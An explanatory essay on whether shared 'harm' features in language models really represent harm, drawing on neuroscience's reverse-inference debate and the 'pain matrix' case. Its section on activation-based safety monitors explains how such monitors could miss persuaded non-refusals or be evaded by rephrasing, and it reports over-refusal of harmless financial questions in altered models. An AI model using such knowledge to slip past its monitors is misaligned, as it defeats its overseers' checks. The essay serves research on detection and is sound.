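# Features Shared Across Different Harms in Language Models, and the Problem of Reverse Inference

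## What is a shared harm feature, and what is claimed from it?

A shared harm feature is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that appears when the model processes any of several kinds of harmful text. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have found such patterns in several models. Some conclude that these models have a general concept of harm.

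The examples of harmful prompts in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) include requests for help coding a virus that deletes files on an infected machine, for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, and for a way to use a stolen ID to claim somebody's tax refund. A feature is a property that the model's internal activity represents. A feature active on all three requests looks like a detector for harm in general.

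*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported features of roughly this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacked software, fed into features that were active on many kinds of harmful request. Those general features fed into features that lead the model to refuse. The paper suggests that the model learns many separate categories of harm during its initial training on raw text, and that later training connects them.

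### How researchers read a model's activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a toy model with only two numbers per token, the request for a virus might give (4, 7) and a request for a backup tool might give (1, 7).

In a real model, a single number in the list rarely has one meaning, because individual neurons tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in the space of activations. The activity along a direction is how far an activation extends that way. In the toy model, the activity along the direction (1, 0) is 4 for the virus request and 1 for the backup request.

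The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means:

*v* = (average activation on harmful texts) − (average activation on harmless texts)

If harmful prompts average (4, 6) in the toy model and harmless ones average (1, 6), the difference is (3, 0), a vector that points along the first number. Park and colleagues computed one such vector for each of eleven kinds of harm, using 100 pairs of prompts for each. They computed another from a set pooled across all eleven kinds and called it the general harm vector. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts, including unintended ones.

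A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, using ten harmful prompts per kind and ten ordinary instructions for comparison. The probes averaged 90 percent accuracy on held-out prompts, but the words that scored highest on the "employment scams" probe included "say", "top" and "stopped". Sharkey and colleagues describe the general problem in their review, which is that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

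With probes and differences of means, the researcher picks the concept first and then looks for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) postpones that choice. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few units out of a very large stock:

activation ≈ constant + Σ (activity of unit *i*) × (direction of unit *i*)

The largest sparse autoencoder that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained for *Scaling Monosemanticity* had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To label a unit, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is active. One unit was easy to label because it was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

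Labels for harm take more judgement. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, examined a reward model, which scores answers during the training of another model. The language model GPT-4o described the top-ranked of their 16,384 units as covering content that is harmful, explicit or discriminatory. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives the label "Derogatory and offensive" to a unit whose sample texts include a bar joke about national habits and a tip to keep a low profile and use aliases, which may well be bad advice but is not derogatory.

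Steering and ablation change the activations instead of reading them. Steering adds or subtracts a direction to see how the output changes. For example, adding (3, 0) to the backup request's (1, 7) gives (4, 7), which the toy model cannot distinguish from the virus request. Ablation removes the activity along a direction, so (4, 7) becomes (0, 7).

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal laboratory notes, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1 percent when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each one. Subtracting a feature they labelled "refuse and redirect" raised accuracy to 93 percent, while subtracting a "harm detection" feature did not reliably raise it. So a model can have separate features for harm and refusal that are both active on the same harmful prompts.

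### What counts as harm in these studies

All of these methods take their definition of harm from the texts they use, and that definition is nearly always a list of harms.

A much-used list is CatQA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* Both Shah and colleagues and Park and colleagues rely on it. It has eleven categories:

- illegal activity
- child abuse
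- hate, harassment and violence
- malware and viruses
- physical harm
- economic harm
- fraud and deception
- adult content
- political campaigning
- privacy violation
- tailored financial advice

Each category has five subcategories, which makes 55, and each subcategory has ten questions, which makes 550.

Political campaigning and tailored financial advice are out of place on a list that includes child abuse. The subcategories of financial advice are personal investment advice, retirement planning, tax planning, real-estate investment and debt management, and those of political campaigning include lobbying and activism. They are on the list because Bhardwaj and colleagues took their categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, and a company can have reasons other than harm for keeping its product out of elections or retirement planning.

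The questions themselves tend towards wrongdoing (the sample question for retirement planning is about exploiting tax loopholes), but some only slightly. For financial advice, Park and colleagues' example of a harmful prompt is a request for a plan to move all one's savings into a single meme stock. That is foolish and might ruin the person asking, but it has little of the malice of the racist post.

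Other lists are no more principled. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) describes HEx-PHI, which has 330 instructions under the same eleven headings as CatQA, and DangerousQA, which has roughly 200 questions. Those questions were generated by prompting a language model with six adjectives, including "racist", "illegal" and "toxic". *Less is Enough* (2026) includes a guideline for judging whether a feature shows "user toxicity". Its rules cover acts as different as arson, defamation and looking for erotica, and a feature can qualify without satisfying all of them.

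### The argument and its weak premise

The reasoning from a shared feature to a concept of harm has three steps:

1. The feature is active across varied harms.
2. These harms have little in common except being harmful.
3. So the feature represents harm.

Step 1 is a measurement, and often a reliable one. The conclusion depends mainly on Step 2, which is a claim about the texts. No measurement inside the model can establish that claim, so somebody has to read the texts and check what else they share.

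The virus, the racist post and the tax fraud are all requests to an assistant, and each describes something alarming. All three break the rules of the companies that run such assistants, and a model with safety training will normally refuse them. Bhardwaj and colleagues print one sample question for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, and all of them begin with "How can I". In seven of the eleven categories, at least one sample also asks how to avoid notice, with phrases like "without getting caught" or "without detection". A feature that tracked concealment rather than harm would therefore be active in most of the categories.

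Matched controls fix some of this. A matched control is a comparison text that shares everything with the harmful text except the harm, or as close to that as the writer can get. Park and colleagues pair a plan for a hidden indoor cannabis farm with a plan for a hidden indoor tomato farm, which holds topic, sentence form and even secrecy constant. Other pairs match less closely. One pairs a request to mock an ethnic group with a request to celebrate one, so emotional tone changes along with harm.

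Park and colleagues also kept only the pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so refusal separates the two sets in their data exactly as well as harm does. They partly address this by reading the activations at the last token of the user's instruction, where earlier work by Zhao and colleagues had located harmfulness as distinct from refusal. How much this helps depends on how reliable that earlier result is.

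The same gap can appear even when researchers word the question carefully. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's parameters encode "a unified concept of harmfulness" or a collection of independent capabilities. They deleted the small set of weights that mattered most for writing malware, and the model also became much worse at producing hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. They say these domains have "no categorical overlap".

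That is strong evidence against fully independent capabilities, but it doesn't show that the common part is a concept of harm, because all these domains can have other things in common. Orgad and colleagues conclude only that the mechanisms share parameters. They also found that the altered models refused more harmless questions about financial advice, which they think happened because the topic is close to what the models had learned to refuse.

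Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for this kind of reasoning, inferring a mental process from observed activity. The inference is weaker when the same activity often occurs without that process.

### Rival readings of a shared feature

At least five readings fit the observation that a feature is active across varied harms. They predict different things for three kinds of text that the usual test sets mostly leave out. The first is harmless but intense text, such as a eulogy or a report of a last-minute winning goal. The second is text about a dull harm, such as a method for getting fake invoices past a company's accounts department. The third is harmful text that the model does not refuse, such as a disguised harmful request that gets past its safety training.

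| Reading: the feature tracks... | Harmless but intense text | Dull harms | Harmful text the model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unified harm concept | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Salience (how much something stands out) | Active | Weak or inactive | Active if the text is striking |
| Negative emotion | Active for the eulogy, inactive for the goal | Weak or inactive | Active if the text is distressing |
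| Refusal or policy | Inactive, unless the model refuses or a rule applies | Active if the model refuses or a rule applies | Inactive if it tracks refusal; active if it tracks policy and a rule applies |
| An artefact of the test texts | Active only if worded like the test prompts | Active only if worded like the test prompts | Active only if worded like the test prompts |

No single column separates all five. A feature that is inactive on the eulogy and the goal could still be a refusal feature, and one that is active on the fake invoices could be tracking company policy. A feature can also be a mixture, because a difference of means will combine harm with alarm if the harmful texts were also the alarming ones.

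Researchers can test these readings directly by building the comparison into a study from the start. *The Pain Axis* (2026) does this for a neighbouring concept. It extracts a direction for pain and compares it with directions for fear, sadness and generic negative valence (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant emotional content is). A substantial part of the pain direction was distinct from fear and negative valence, though it overlapped moderately with sadness. A harm feature that passed the same comparison would be much harder to dismiss as negative emotion.

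### Why monitors depend on the answer

Companies already monitor models' internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses in its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. In January 2026, Anthropic described a probe that screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 also begin by screening internal activations.

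A monitor built on a shared harm feature would fail in different ways depending on what the feature represents. If it represents refusal, the monitor would miss cases where a user had persuaded the model not to refuse, which is when it is most needed. If it represents salience, the monitor would wrongly flag novelists and emergency nurses. If it depends on the wording of the test prompts, an attacker could evade the monitor by rephrasing.

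The problem is acute in cybersecurity because the same capability serves defence and attack. Anthropic's example is scanning code for vulnerabilities, which defenders need to do but which can also be the first step of an attack. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured how a broad harm direction performs in cases like this. The direction was the difference of means between 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, computed separately for each of five models. On new requests of the same broad kind, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99 percent of the time.

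Schwarz then tested the broad harm direction on 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, only one of which asked for something harmful. The ranking figure fell to between 70 and 86 percent, depending on the model. With the alarm threshold still set from the broad data, the monitor for a modified version of Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Schwarz also trained new readouts on matched pairs, and these distinguished the harmful requests from the harmless ones in all three models tested. The activations therefore contained the information, but the broad harm direction had failed to isolate it.

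## What is reverse inference, and when is it sound?

Cognitive neuroscientists reason in two directions between mental processes and brain activity. In forward inference, they predict the activity from the process. If frightening tasks have usually activated the amygdala, a researcher can expect the next frightening task to activate it too. In reverse inference, they infer the process from the activity, as when a researcher sees an active amygdala during a new task and concludes that the volunteers were afraid.

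Forward inference concerns P(activity | process), the probability of the activity given the process, and reverse inference concerns P(process | activity). One can be high while the other is low. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, quote an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. Suppose that difficult working-memory tasks activate part of the prefrontal cortex 80 percent of the time. Tasks involving pain or the recognition of emotions might activate the same region just as often, so activity there doesn't imply an 80 percent chance that the person is doing a memory task.

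Claims about harm features usually involve both forward and reverse inference. A researcher first shows that harmful prompts activate a feature, then treats activity in that feature as a sign of harm.

The forward part also has weaknesses. Neuroscientists usually establish it by subtraction, comparing two tasks that should differ only in the process of interest, but critics doubt that any two tasks differ in only one process. A difference of means relies on the same assumption about harmful and harmless prompts. According to the abstract of the philosopher Adina Roskies's talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (UC Irvine, 2025), reverse inference is "overly maligned" and forward inference is more problematic than her colleagues have recognised.

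### Broca's area and language

The standard analysis of reverse inference is *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), by the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack. He complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in brain-imaging papers, and admitted that his own papers contained it. In one of his examples, volunteers in a scanner could punish people who had cheated them in an economic game. Punishing them activated the dorsal striatum, which other studies had linked to reward, so the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

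As a piece of deductive logic the argument fails. "If the process occurs, the region is active; the region is active; so the process is occurring" has the same form as "if it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained". It would be valid only if nothing but that process activated the region. But scientists use evidence that falls short of proof all the time, so Poldrack asked how much evidence the activity provides. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

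P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / [P(activity | process) × P(process) + P(activity | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior, meaning how probable the process was before anyone looked at the scan. P(activity | process) is the sensitivity of the activity as a sign of the process. P(activity | no process) is the rate of false positives, and one minus that rate is the specificity. The rule is easier to use with odds:

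odds after seeing the activity = odds before × P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process)

The final ratio is the Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio. By a common convention, a value between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate, and more than 10 is strong.

To get real numbers, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested the inference from activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide in that area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it:

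| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19 percent) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 percent), so the Bayes factor is about 2.3. If the prior probability that a comparison involves language is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.69. This is weak evidence, even though the link between Broca's area and language is probably one of the best known between a brain region and a mental ability.

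The prior of 0.5 was only an illustration. Language comparisons made up 27 percent of the BrainMap database, and using that as the prior gives a probability of 45 percent (166 of the 365 comparisons with activity). Activity in the region, with no other information about the experiment, therefore left language less likely than not. With a prior of 10 percent, the probability is 20 percent. Poldrack thought low priors would be typical, because researchers tend to use reverse inference to explain unexpected activity in tasks designed to study something else.

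The Bayes factor also depended on the size of the region he measured. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. Broca's area, as anatomists commonly define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so a paper that reports only "activity in Broca's area" offers rather poor evidence. The database was also limited because it listed mental processes under broad headings such as "attention", "memory" and "language". An activation cannot be good evidence for a poorly defined process, and lists of harms that put retirement planning beside child abuse create a similar problem for reverse inference in language models.

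Poldrack suggested two remedies, which follow from the formula. Researchers can look for more selective activity, perhaps in networks of regions, or they can raise the prior with other evidence. His example was a study of moral dilemmas that had inferred emotion from brain activity. The researchers also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing a man off a bridge to save several others, and interpreted the delay as a sign of emotional conflict.

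### From counting by hand to decoding

Counting comparisons for one region at a time is slow, and few researchers did it. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe the main successor, Neurosynth, which Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011. This software extracts the coordinates of brain activity from published papers, along with terms that occur often in the text, such as "working memory". From more than 14,000 studies, it can estimate how often papers that use a term report activity at a given point, and how often other papers do. It then uses Bayes' rule to rank the terms for that point.

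In a paper of the same year, Poldrack wrote that reverse inference could be very useful for generating hypotheses, especially when it drew on real data instead of an informal reading of the literature. Neurosynth supplies such data, but by default it gives every term an unrealistic prior of 0.5, although memory appears in 16 percent of the studies and pain in only 3.5 percent. Using those percentages as priors would not obviously be better, since they reflect what neuroscientists study, not how often people remember things or are in pain.

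The database did show how badly informal reverse inference can go wrong. Poldrack's slides for a lecture, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote a published claim that voters who disliked the politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture, based on increased activity in their insula. A few years later, a piece in the *New York Times* cited activity in the same region as evidence that people love their iPhones. Poldrack replied, in a passage that Yarkoni quotes in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, that the front part of the insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Even if love activated the region every time, the Bayes factor could therefore be only about 3 (1 divided by one third).

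### Defences, and the replies to them

Some neuroscientists thought Poldrack had shown that reverse inference is always a mistake. He objected to this reading in 2013, prompted by Hutzler's *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se* (2014), which had just appeared online. Peer reviewers had begun to use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which he said he would never use.

Hutzler defended reverse inference by calculating it within one task, so that every probability in Bayes' rule is conditional on that task. A brain region might respond to twenty mental processes and still be a good sign of one of them during a reading test, if the test never involves the other nineteen. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis and added that he and a colleague had made a similar point in 2004. But he thought it mattered little in ordinary practice, because researchers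 almost always use reverse inference on tasks where they don't know what to expect.

Both of them seem to be right, and their arguments apply readily to language models. If a company measures how often a feature is active on harmful and harmless requests to its own coding assistant, the figures should hold for that assistant as long as its traffic stays much the same. The company can't use them to infer what the feature means in a novel or a court judgment.

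Another defence avoids the prior. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, the philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2014 that reverse inference should compare only likelihoods, such as whether the activity is more probable if the task involves language than if it involves music. Ian Hacking had called this the logic of support in 1965, meaning that data support one hypothesis over another if they are more probable under the first. Researchers then don't have to estimate how probable either hypothesis was to begin with, or list everything else that might activate the region.

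This comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because language may fit the data better than music does even when the true explanation is a third process that nobody considered. Philosophers call this choosing the best of a bad lot. Critics raised the same objection when two neuroscientists argued that a brain region was selective for pain after closely comparing pain with only three alternatives. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) adds that a researcher who keeps searching for an impressive fit will easily find a hypothesis that makes the data more probable than its rival does. This objection applies to labels for the units of a sparse autoencoder, because we should expect a label to fit the texts that inspired it.

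The third defence relies on better tools. Del Pinal and Nathan, in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, separate inferences based on the location of brain activity from a newer kind based on its patterns. In the newer kind, a classifier learns to tell from brain activity which of two tasks people are doing. A probe on a language model works the same way. Researchers do not need to assume anything about what a brain region does, because the training scans come from the same experiment and are labelled with the task that produced them.

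The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf gives the fullest reply in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*. He distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which brain activity is merely a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity is a sign of the process because it carries the process out. A good sign of a disorder can be merely an effect of it, as with haemoglobin A1C, which doctors use as a sign of diabetes. Similarly, if one brain region carries out a process and reliably triggers activity in another, both regions predict the process equally well even though only the first carries it out.

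A classifier will use any information that improves its predictions. If two tasks require different hand movements, it can use activity in the motor cortex to tell them apart, whatever the tasks were meant to test. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) describes a study in which researchers could use 30 percent of the points they measured, spread over almost every major part of the brain, to decode whether people were receiving rewards. Interpreting a classifier's weights is no safer than interpreting its successes. The weights that predict best can give a region with no information about the task twice as much importance as the region that has it, because the uninformative region helps to cancel noise that the two share.

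Weiskopf's objections apply with little change to probes, which also detect correlations. High accuracy also does not show that a finding will generalize. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that studies which decode very specific stimuli typically trade generality across contexts for accuracy. There was little evidence that their classifiers would work at another site, with other people or in another experimental design.

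A system may also represent information that it does not use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object. Language models likewise encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. A probe might therefore detect harm perfectly from a layer whose information about harm has no effect on the model's answer.

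### From an active feature to a harmful prompt

Work on harm features uses two kinds of reverse inference, which need different evidence. Detection means inferring what the model is processing at that moment from one activation, such as concluding that a prompt is harmful because the feature is active on it. Interpretation means inferring what a feature represents from its activations over many texts. For example, if a feature is active on viruses, racist posts and tax fraud, a researcher might conclude that it represents harm.

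Detection results depend heavily on which harmless texts are counted. Suppose a company's model receives 1,000 prompts. Of these, 20 are harmful, 100 are harmless but intense, such as eulogies, crime fiction and reports from emergency wards, and 880 are harmless and plain.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Feature active on | Prompts with an active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 90% | 18 |
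| Intense but harmless | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Plain | 880 | 1% | 8.8 |
| All | 1,000 | | 66.8 |

The feature is active on about 67 prompts, of which 18 are harmful, so inferring harm from an active feature is correct in 27 percent of cases. Most of the false positives come from the eulogies and the crime fiction.

Now suppose that a researcher evaluates the same feature on a balanced test set, half harmful prompts and half plain ones. The feature is active on 90 percent of the harmful prompts and 1 percent of the plain ones, so when it is active, the prompt is harmful in 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) of cases, or 99 percent. The feature and its sensitivity are the same as before, but the test set leaves out the intense prompts and raises the share of harmful ones from 2 percent to 50.

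Either change alone would mislead. If the balanced test used intense prompts instead of plain ones, 69 percent of the prompts that activate the feature would involve harm (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40)). That happens to be Poldrack's figure for Broca's area, so against the texts most likely to be confused with harm, this apparently excellent feature is about as selective as Broca's area is for language.

The base rate matters even when the evidence is strong. The feature is active on 5 percent of all 980 harmless prompts, so its specificity is 95 percent and its Bayes factor is 90/5, or 18, which is usually considered strong evidence. It raises the odds of harm from 1:49 to slightly better than 1:3, a large increase, but harm is still improbable. If only 2 prompts in 1,000 were harmful, with plain ones making up the difference, an active feature would mean harm less than 4 percent of the time. Calzavarini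 and Cevolani found that neuroscientists judge reverse inferences sometimes by the final probability and sometimes by the Bayes factor, without discussing how the two are related. The choice can change whether an inference looks good, as it does here, where the Bayes factor is high but the final probability is low.

Whether 27 percent is good enough depends on how the company uses the feature. It would work fairly well as the first stage of a monitor, because it would pass 67 prompts instead of 1,000 to a slower and more careful classifier, and those 67 would include 18 of the 20 harmful ones. An inactive feature would also be informative, since only 2 of the remaining 933 prompts are harmful. But if the company blocked every prompt with an active feature, it would block 49 harmless prompts to stop 18 harmful ones.

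These numbers are invented, but Schwarz's test of a broad harm direction on closely matched requests showed a real error of this kind. Similar errors occur with features for other concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a candidate "reasoning" feature that was also active on physical instructions with the right grammar.

Detection is sound when someone has measured the error rates on the kinds of text the monitor will process, in roughly the same proportions. It does not require any view about what the feature represents. For example, if a model refused every harmful prompt and no others, a feature that represented only refusal would detect harmful prompts perfectly.

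### From many active cases to a meaning

To interpret a feature, we have to explain why it is active where it is. Neuroscientists face the same task when a brain region responds to activities that seem unrelated. In a case described by Calzavarini and Cevolani, Genon and colleagues found that part of the premotor cortex was active during explicit memory, the imagining of scenes and deception. They proposed that the region performs some more abstract operation common to all three, and later suggested that this operation was processing sequences. We reason in much the same way when we see that a feature is active for viruses, racist posts and tax fraud and conclude that it represents "harm".

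Genon and colleagues offered their idea as speculation, and Calzavarini and Cevolani defend it as such. They call this weak reverse inference, which proposes a hypothesis worth testing, whereas strong reverse inference gives a reason to accept one. A feature's activity across eleven kinds of harm justifies the weak inference that the feature might represent harm. A strong inference would have to compare harm with other things the feature might represent.

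Bayes' rule covers this comparison too, with hypotheses about the feature in place of hypotheses about the prompt:

odds of harm against a rival, after the test = odds before × P(results | harm reading) / P(results | rival reading)

Suppose the rival explanation is salience, meaning that the feature tracks whatever stands out. The harmful prompts in a test set are usually all striking, so assume that the feature has a 95 percent chance of being active in any one category of harm under either reading. Assume also, for simplicity, that the categories are independent. If a researcher tests malware and finds the feature active, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the odds don't change. If the feature is also active for hate speech, the ratio is 1 × 1. It is still 1 after all eleven categories of CatQA, and after all 55 subcategories, so if harm and salience were equally probable before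 the study, they remain equally probable after it.

The extra categories do count against narrow readings. If the feature represented only malware, it might have a 5 percent chance of being active in any other category. Each additional category in which it is active then multiplies the odds against the malware reading by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and three of them multiply the odds by nearly 7,000. A study that covers many harms can thus show convincingly that a feature is broad, but this does not distinguish between harm, salience, refusal and negative emotion, which are all broad.

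Even if the rivals never make exactly the same predictions, small differences between them may not add up to strong evidence for harm. Suppose that harm gives a 95 percent chance of activity in each category and salience gives 90 percent. Each active category then favours harm by a factor of about 1.06, and 55 of them together favour it by a factor of about 20. But nobody has a theory of salience precise enough to separate 90 percent from 95. The multiplication also assumes that the 55 results are independent. They are not if every prompt has similar wording or comes from the same list of company rules, because one unnoticed common cause could then account for all of them.

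*How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* has a name for the mistake of treating results as support for a theory merely because they agree with its predictions: the "consistency fallacy". To learn something, a researcher needs cases in which the rivals disagree. Henson (2006), in a companion to Poldrack's paper, recommended using brain scans in this way, by looking for qualitatively different patterns of activity that distinguish one cognitive theory from another. (Confusingly, he called this "forward inference" as well.)

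Two short texts, the fake invoices and the last-minute winning goal, are enough to show the difference. The feature might have a 95 percent chance of being active on the invoices under the harm reading, and a 20 percent chance under the salience reading. On the goal, it might have a 5 percent chance under the harm reading and a 90 percent chance under the salience reading.

If the feature is active on the invoices, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75 in favour of harm. If it is inactive on the goal, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Together, these results multiply the odds of harm by about 45, which would raise its probability from 50 to 98 percent. If the feature is active on the goal instead, that result favours salience by 18 to 1 and outweighs the invoice result. These probabilities are guesses too, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot, whereas the factor of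 20 disappears if the 90 percent turns out to be 95. A real study would use many texts of each type, since any single text may be unusual in other ways.

The same two texts do little to separate the harm reading from the refusal reading, because both readings predict the same results for these texts. Telling them apart requires a harmful request that the model answers, or a harmless one that it refuses.

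## What happened when neuroscientists found one brain network for pain?

Painful heat, pinpricks and laser pulses to the skin activate much the same brain regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and the somatosensory areas (which process touch). Neuroscientists came to call these regions the "pain matrix", and many took activity there as a sign of pain. They had found one pattern across many painful conditions, much as interpretability researchers have found one feature across many harms. Neuroscientists argued for years about whether pain explained the pattern.

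### From shared regions to shared pain

*A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"* (Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues, 2011) traces the name "pain matrix" to the "neuromatrix", a network that the psychologist Ronald Melzack proposed in 1989. Pain was only one of many experiences that Melzack's network could produce. Later researchers added the word "pain" and the idea that the network was specific to it. Some thought that pain arose from the pattern of activity across all the regions. Others thought that each region had its own function, with the somatosensory areas handling the physical sensation and the anterior cingulate handling its unpleasantness.

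*Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* gives the two usual arguments that the pain matrix is specific to pain. Its regions respond consistently when people are in pain, and the response is often stronger when the pain is worse. Both are forward inferences, and both would also hold for a network that responded to anything intense. Researchers still used activity in the pain matrix to argue that patients in a minimally conscious state can feel pain, and that people who watch somebody else being hurt feel a kind of mirrored pain. These scans have also served as medico-legal evidence.

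The best-known extension was to social rejection. In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) scanned college students (13, according to Scientific American) during a computer game of catch. The students believed that the two other players were people in other scanners, but a program controlled both. In the first scan, the students could only watch, supposedly because of a technical fault. In the second, they joined the game. In the third, they received seven throws, and then the other players ignored them for about 45 more.

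The dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate was more active when the others excluded the students than when they included them. Activity there also rose with the distress the students reported afterwards, with correlations of 0.88 at one location and 0.75 at another. Part of the right prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to controlling pain, was more active in students who felt less distress. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social and physical pain "share a common neuroanatomical basis".

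Nobody in the study received a painful stimulus. The connection to physical pain came from earlier papers in which pain had activated the same regions, so the conclusion was a reverse inference. Pain and rejection are both unpleasant and hard to ignore, and a region that tracked either property would respond to both.

Eisenberger and colleagues considered whether the cingulate was responding to attention instead of distress. They thought this unlikely because its activity correlated strongly with distress, and because the region was more active while the students watched the game than while they played, even though playing takes more attention.

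Neither reply rules out salience. A student who finds the exclusion more upsetting will presumably also find it harder to ignore, so distress and salience should rise together. A game that a student cannot join because of a technical fault might well stand out more than one the student is playing, even if playing takes more effort than watching. The correlation of 0.88 is also probably too high, since the sample was small and the figure comes from a point chosen for its strong correlation.

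### Painless stimuli and people who feel no pain

Mouraux and colleagues tested the salience explanation. They gave 14 volunteers a random sequence of painful stimuli, ordinary touches, sounds and visual stimuli, and asked how salient each kind was. The average ratings were 6.1 for pain, 5.2 for touch, 5.1 for sound and 5.0 for vision. These differences were not statistically significant, but a study of 14 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

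All four kinds of stimulus produced very similar responses in the anterior cingulate, the insula, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the thalamus. Activity common to all four kinds, plus a smaller amount that pain shared only with touch, accounted for the whole response to pain. At the resolution of a brain scanner, none of the response was unique to pain. The size of the common response correlated with salience ratings.

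Volunteers who expect an occasional painful stimulus might brace themselves at every sound, so Mouraux and colleagues ran a second experiment using only sounds, with another group of 14. Rare new sounds, and sounds the volunteers had to listen for, activated much the same regions as before, although these volunteers had no pain to anticipate.

Other experiments weakened the remaining arguments for specificity. *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* compares pain and touch at equal perceived intensity. Activity in most of the pain matrix rose with intensity for both, so a stronger response to worse pain is not evidence that the regions are specific to pain. Discover's *The Myth of the Brain's Pain Matrix?* cites a 2016 study with electrodes inside the human insula, where responses to painful stimuli were not specific to pain either.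 This makes it less likely that brain scanners were just too coarse to show a specific response.

Defenders of the pain matrix could still object that a salient sound or touch might hurt slightly. To answer this, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues scanned two people who had never been able to feel pain (*The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, 2016). Both had a mutation that disables a sodium channel in the nerves outside the brain, which abolishes pain but leaves touch intact. The researchers gave them and four healthy volunteers of similar age 24 one-second jabs each to the back of the hand, using a tip 0.2 millimetres wide.

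The two groups rated the strength of the sensation almost equally, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The healthy volunteers rated the jabs 3.2 out of 10 for pain, while the other two people felt no pain. Yet those two people had normal activity in the pain matrix, and the groups did not differ significantly across the whole network or in any of its main regions.

Comparing two people who could not feel pain with four who could would reveal only very large differences, so it cannot establish that the groups are equal. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that this activity means pain, and both people who could not feel pain were counterexamples. The neuroscientist Tor Wager made a better objection in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*. He said that the researchers should have increased the stimulus gradually and compared how activity changed in people who could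 feel pain and in the two who could not. Without this step, they had not isolated the part of the healthy response that related to pain, so they could not tell whether the two people lacked it.

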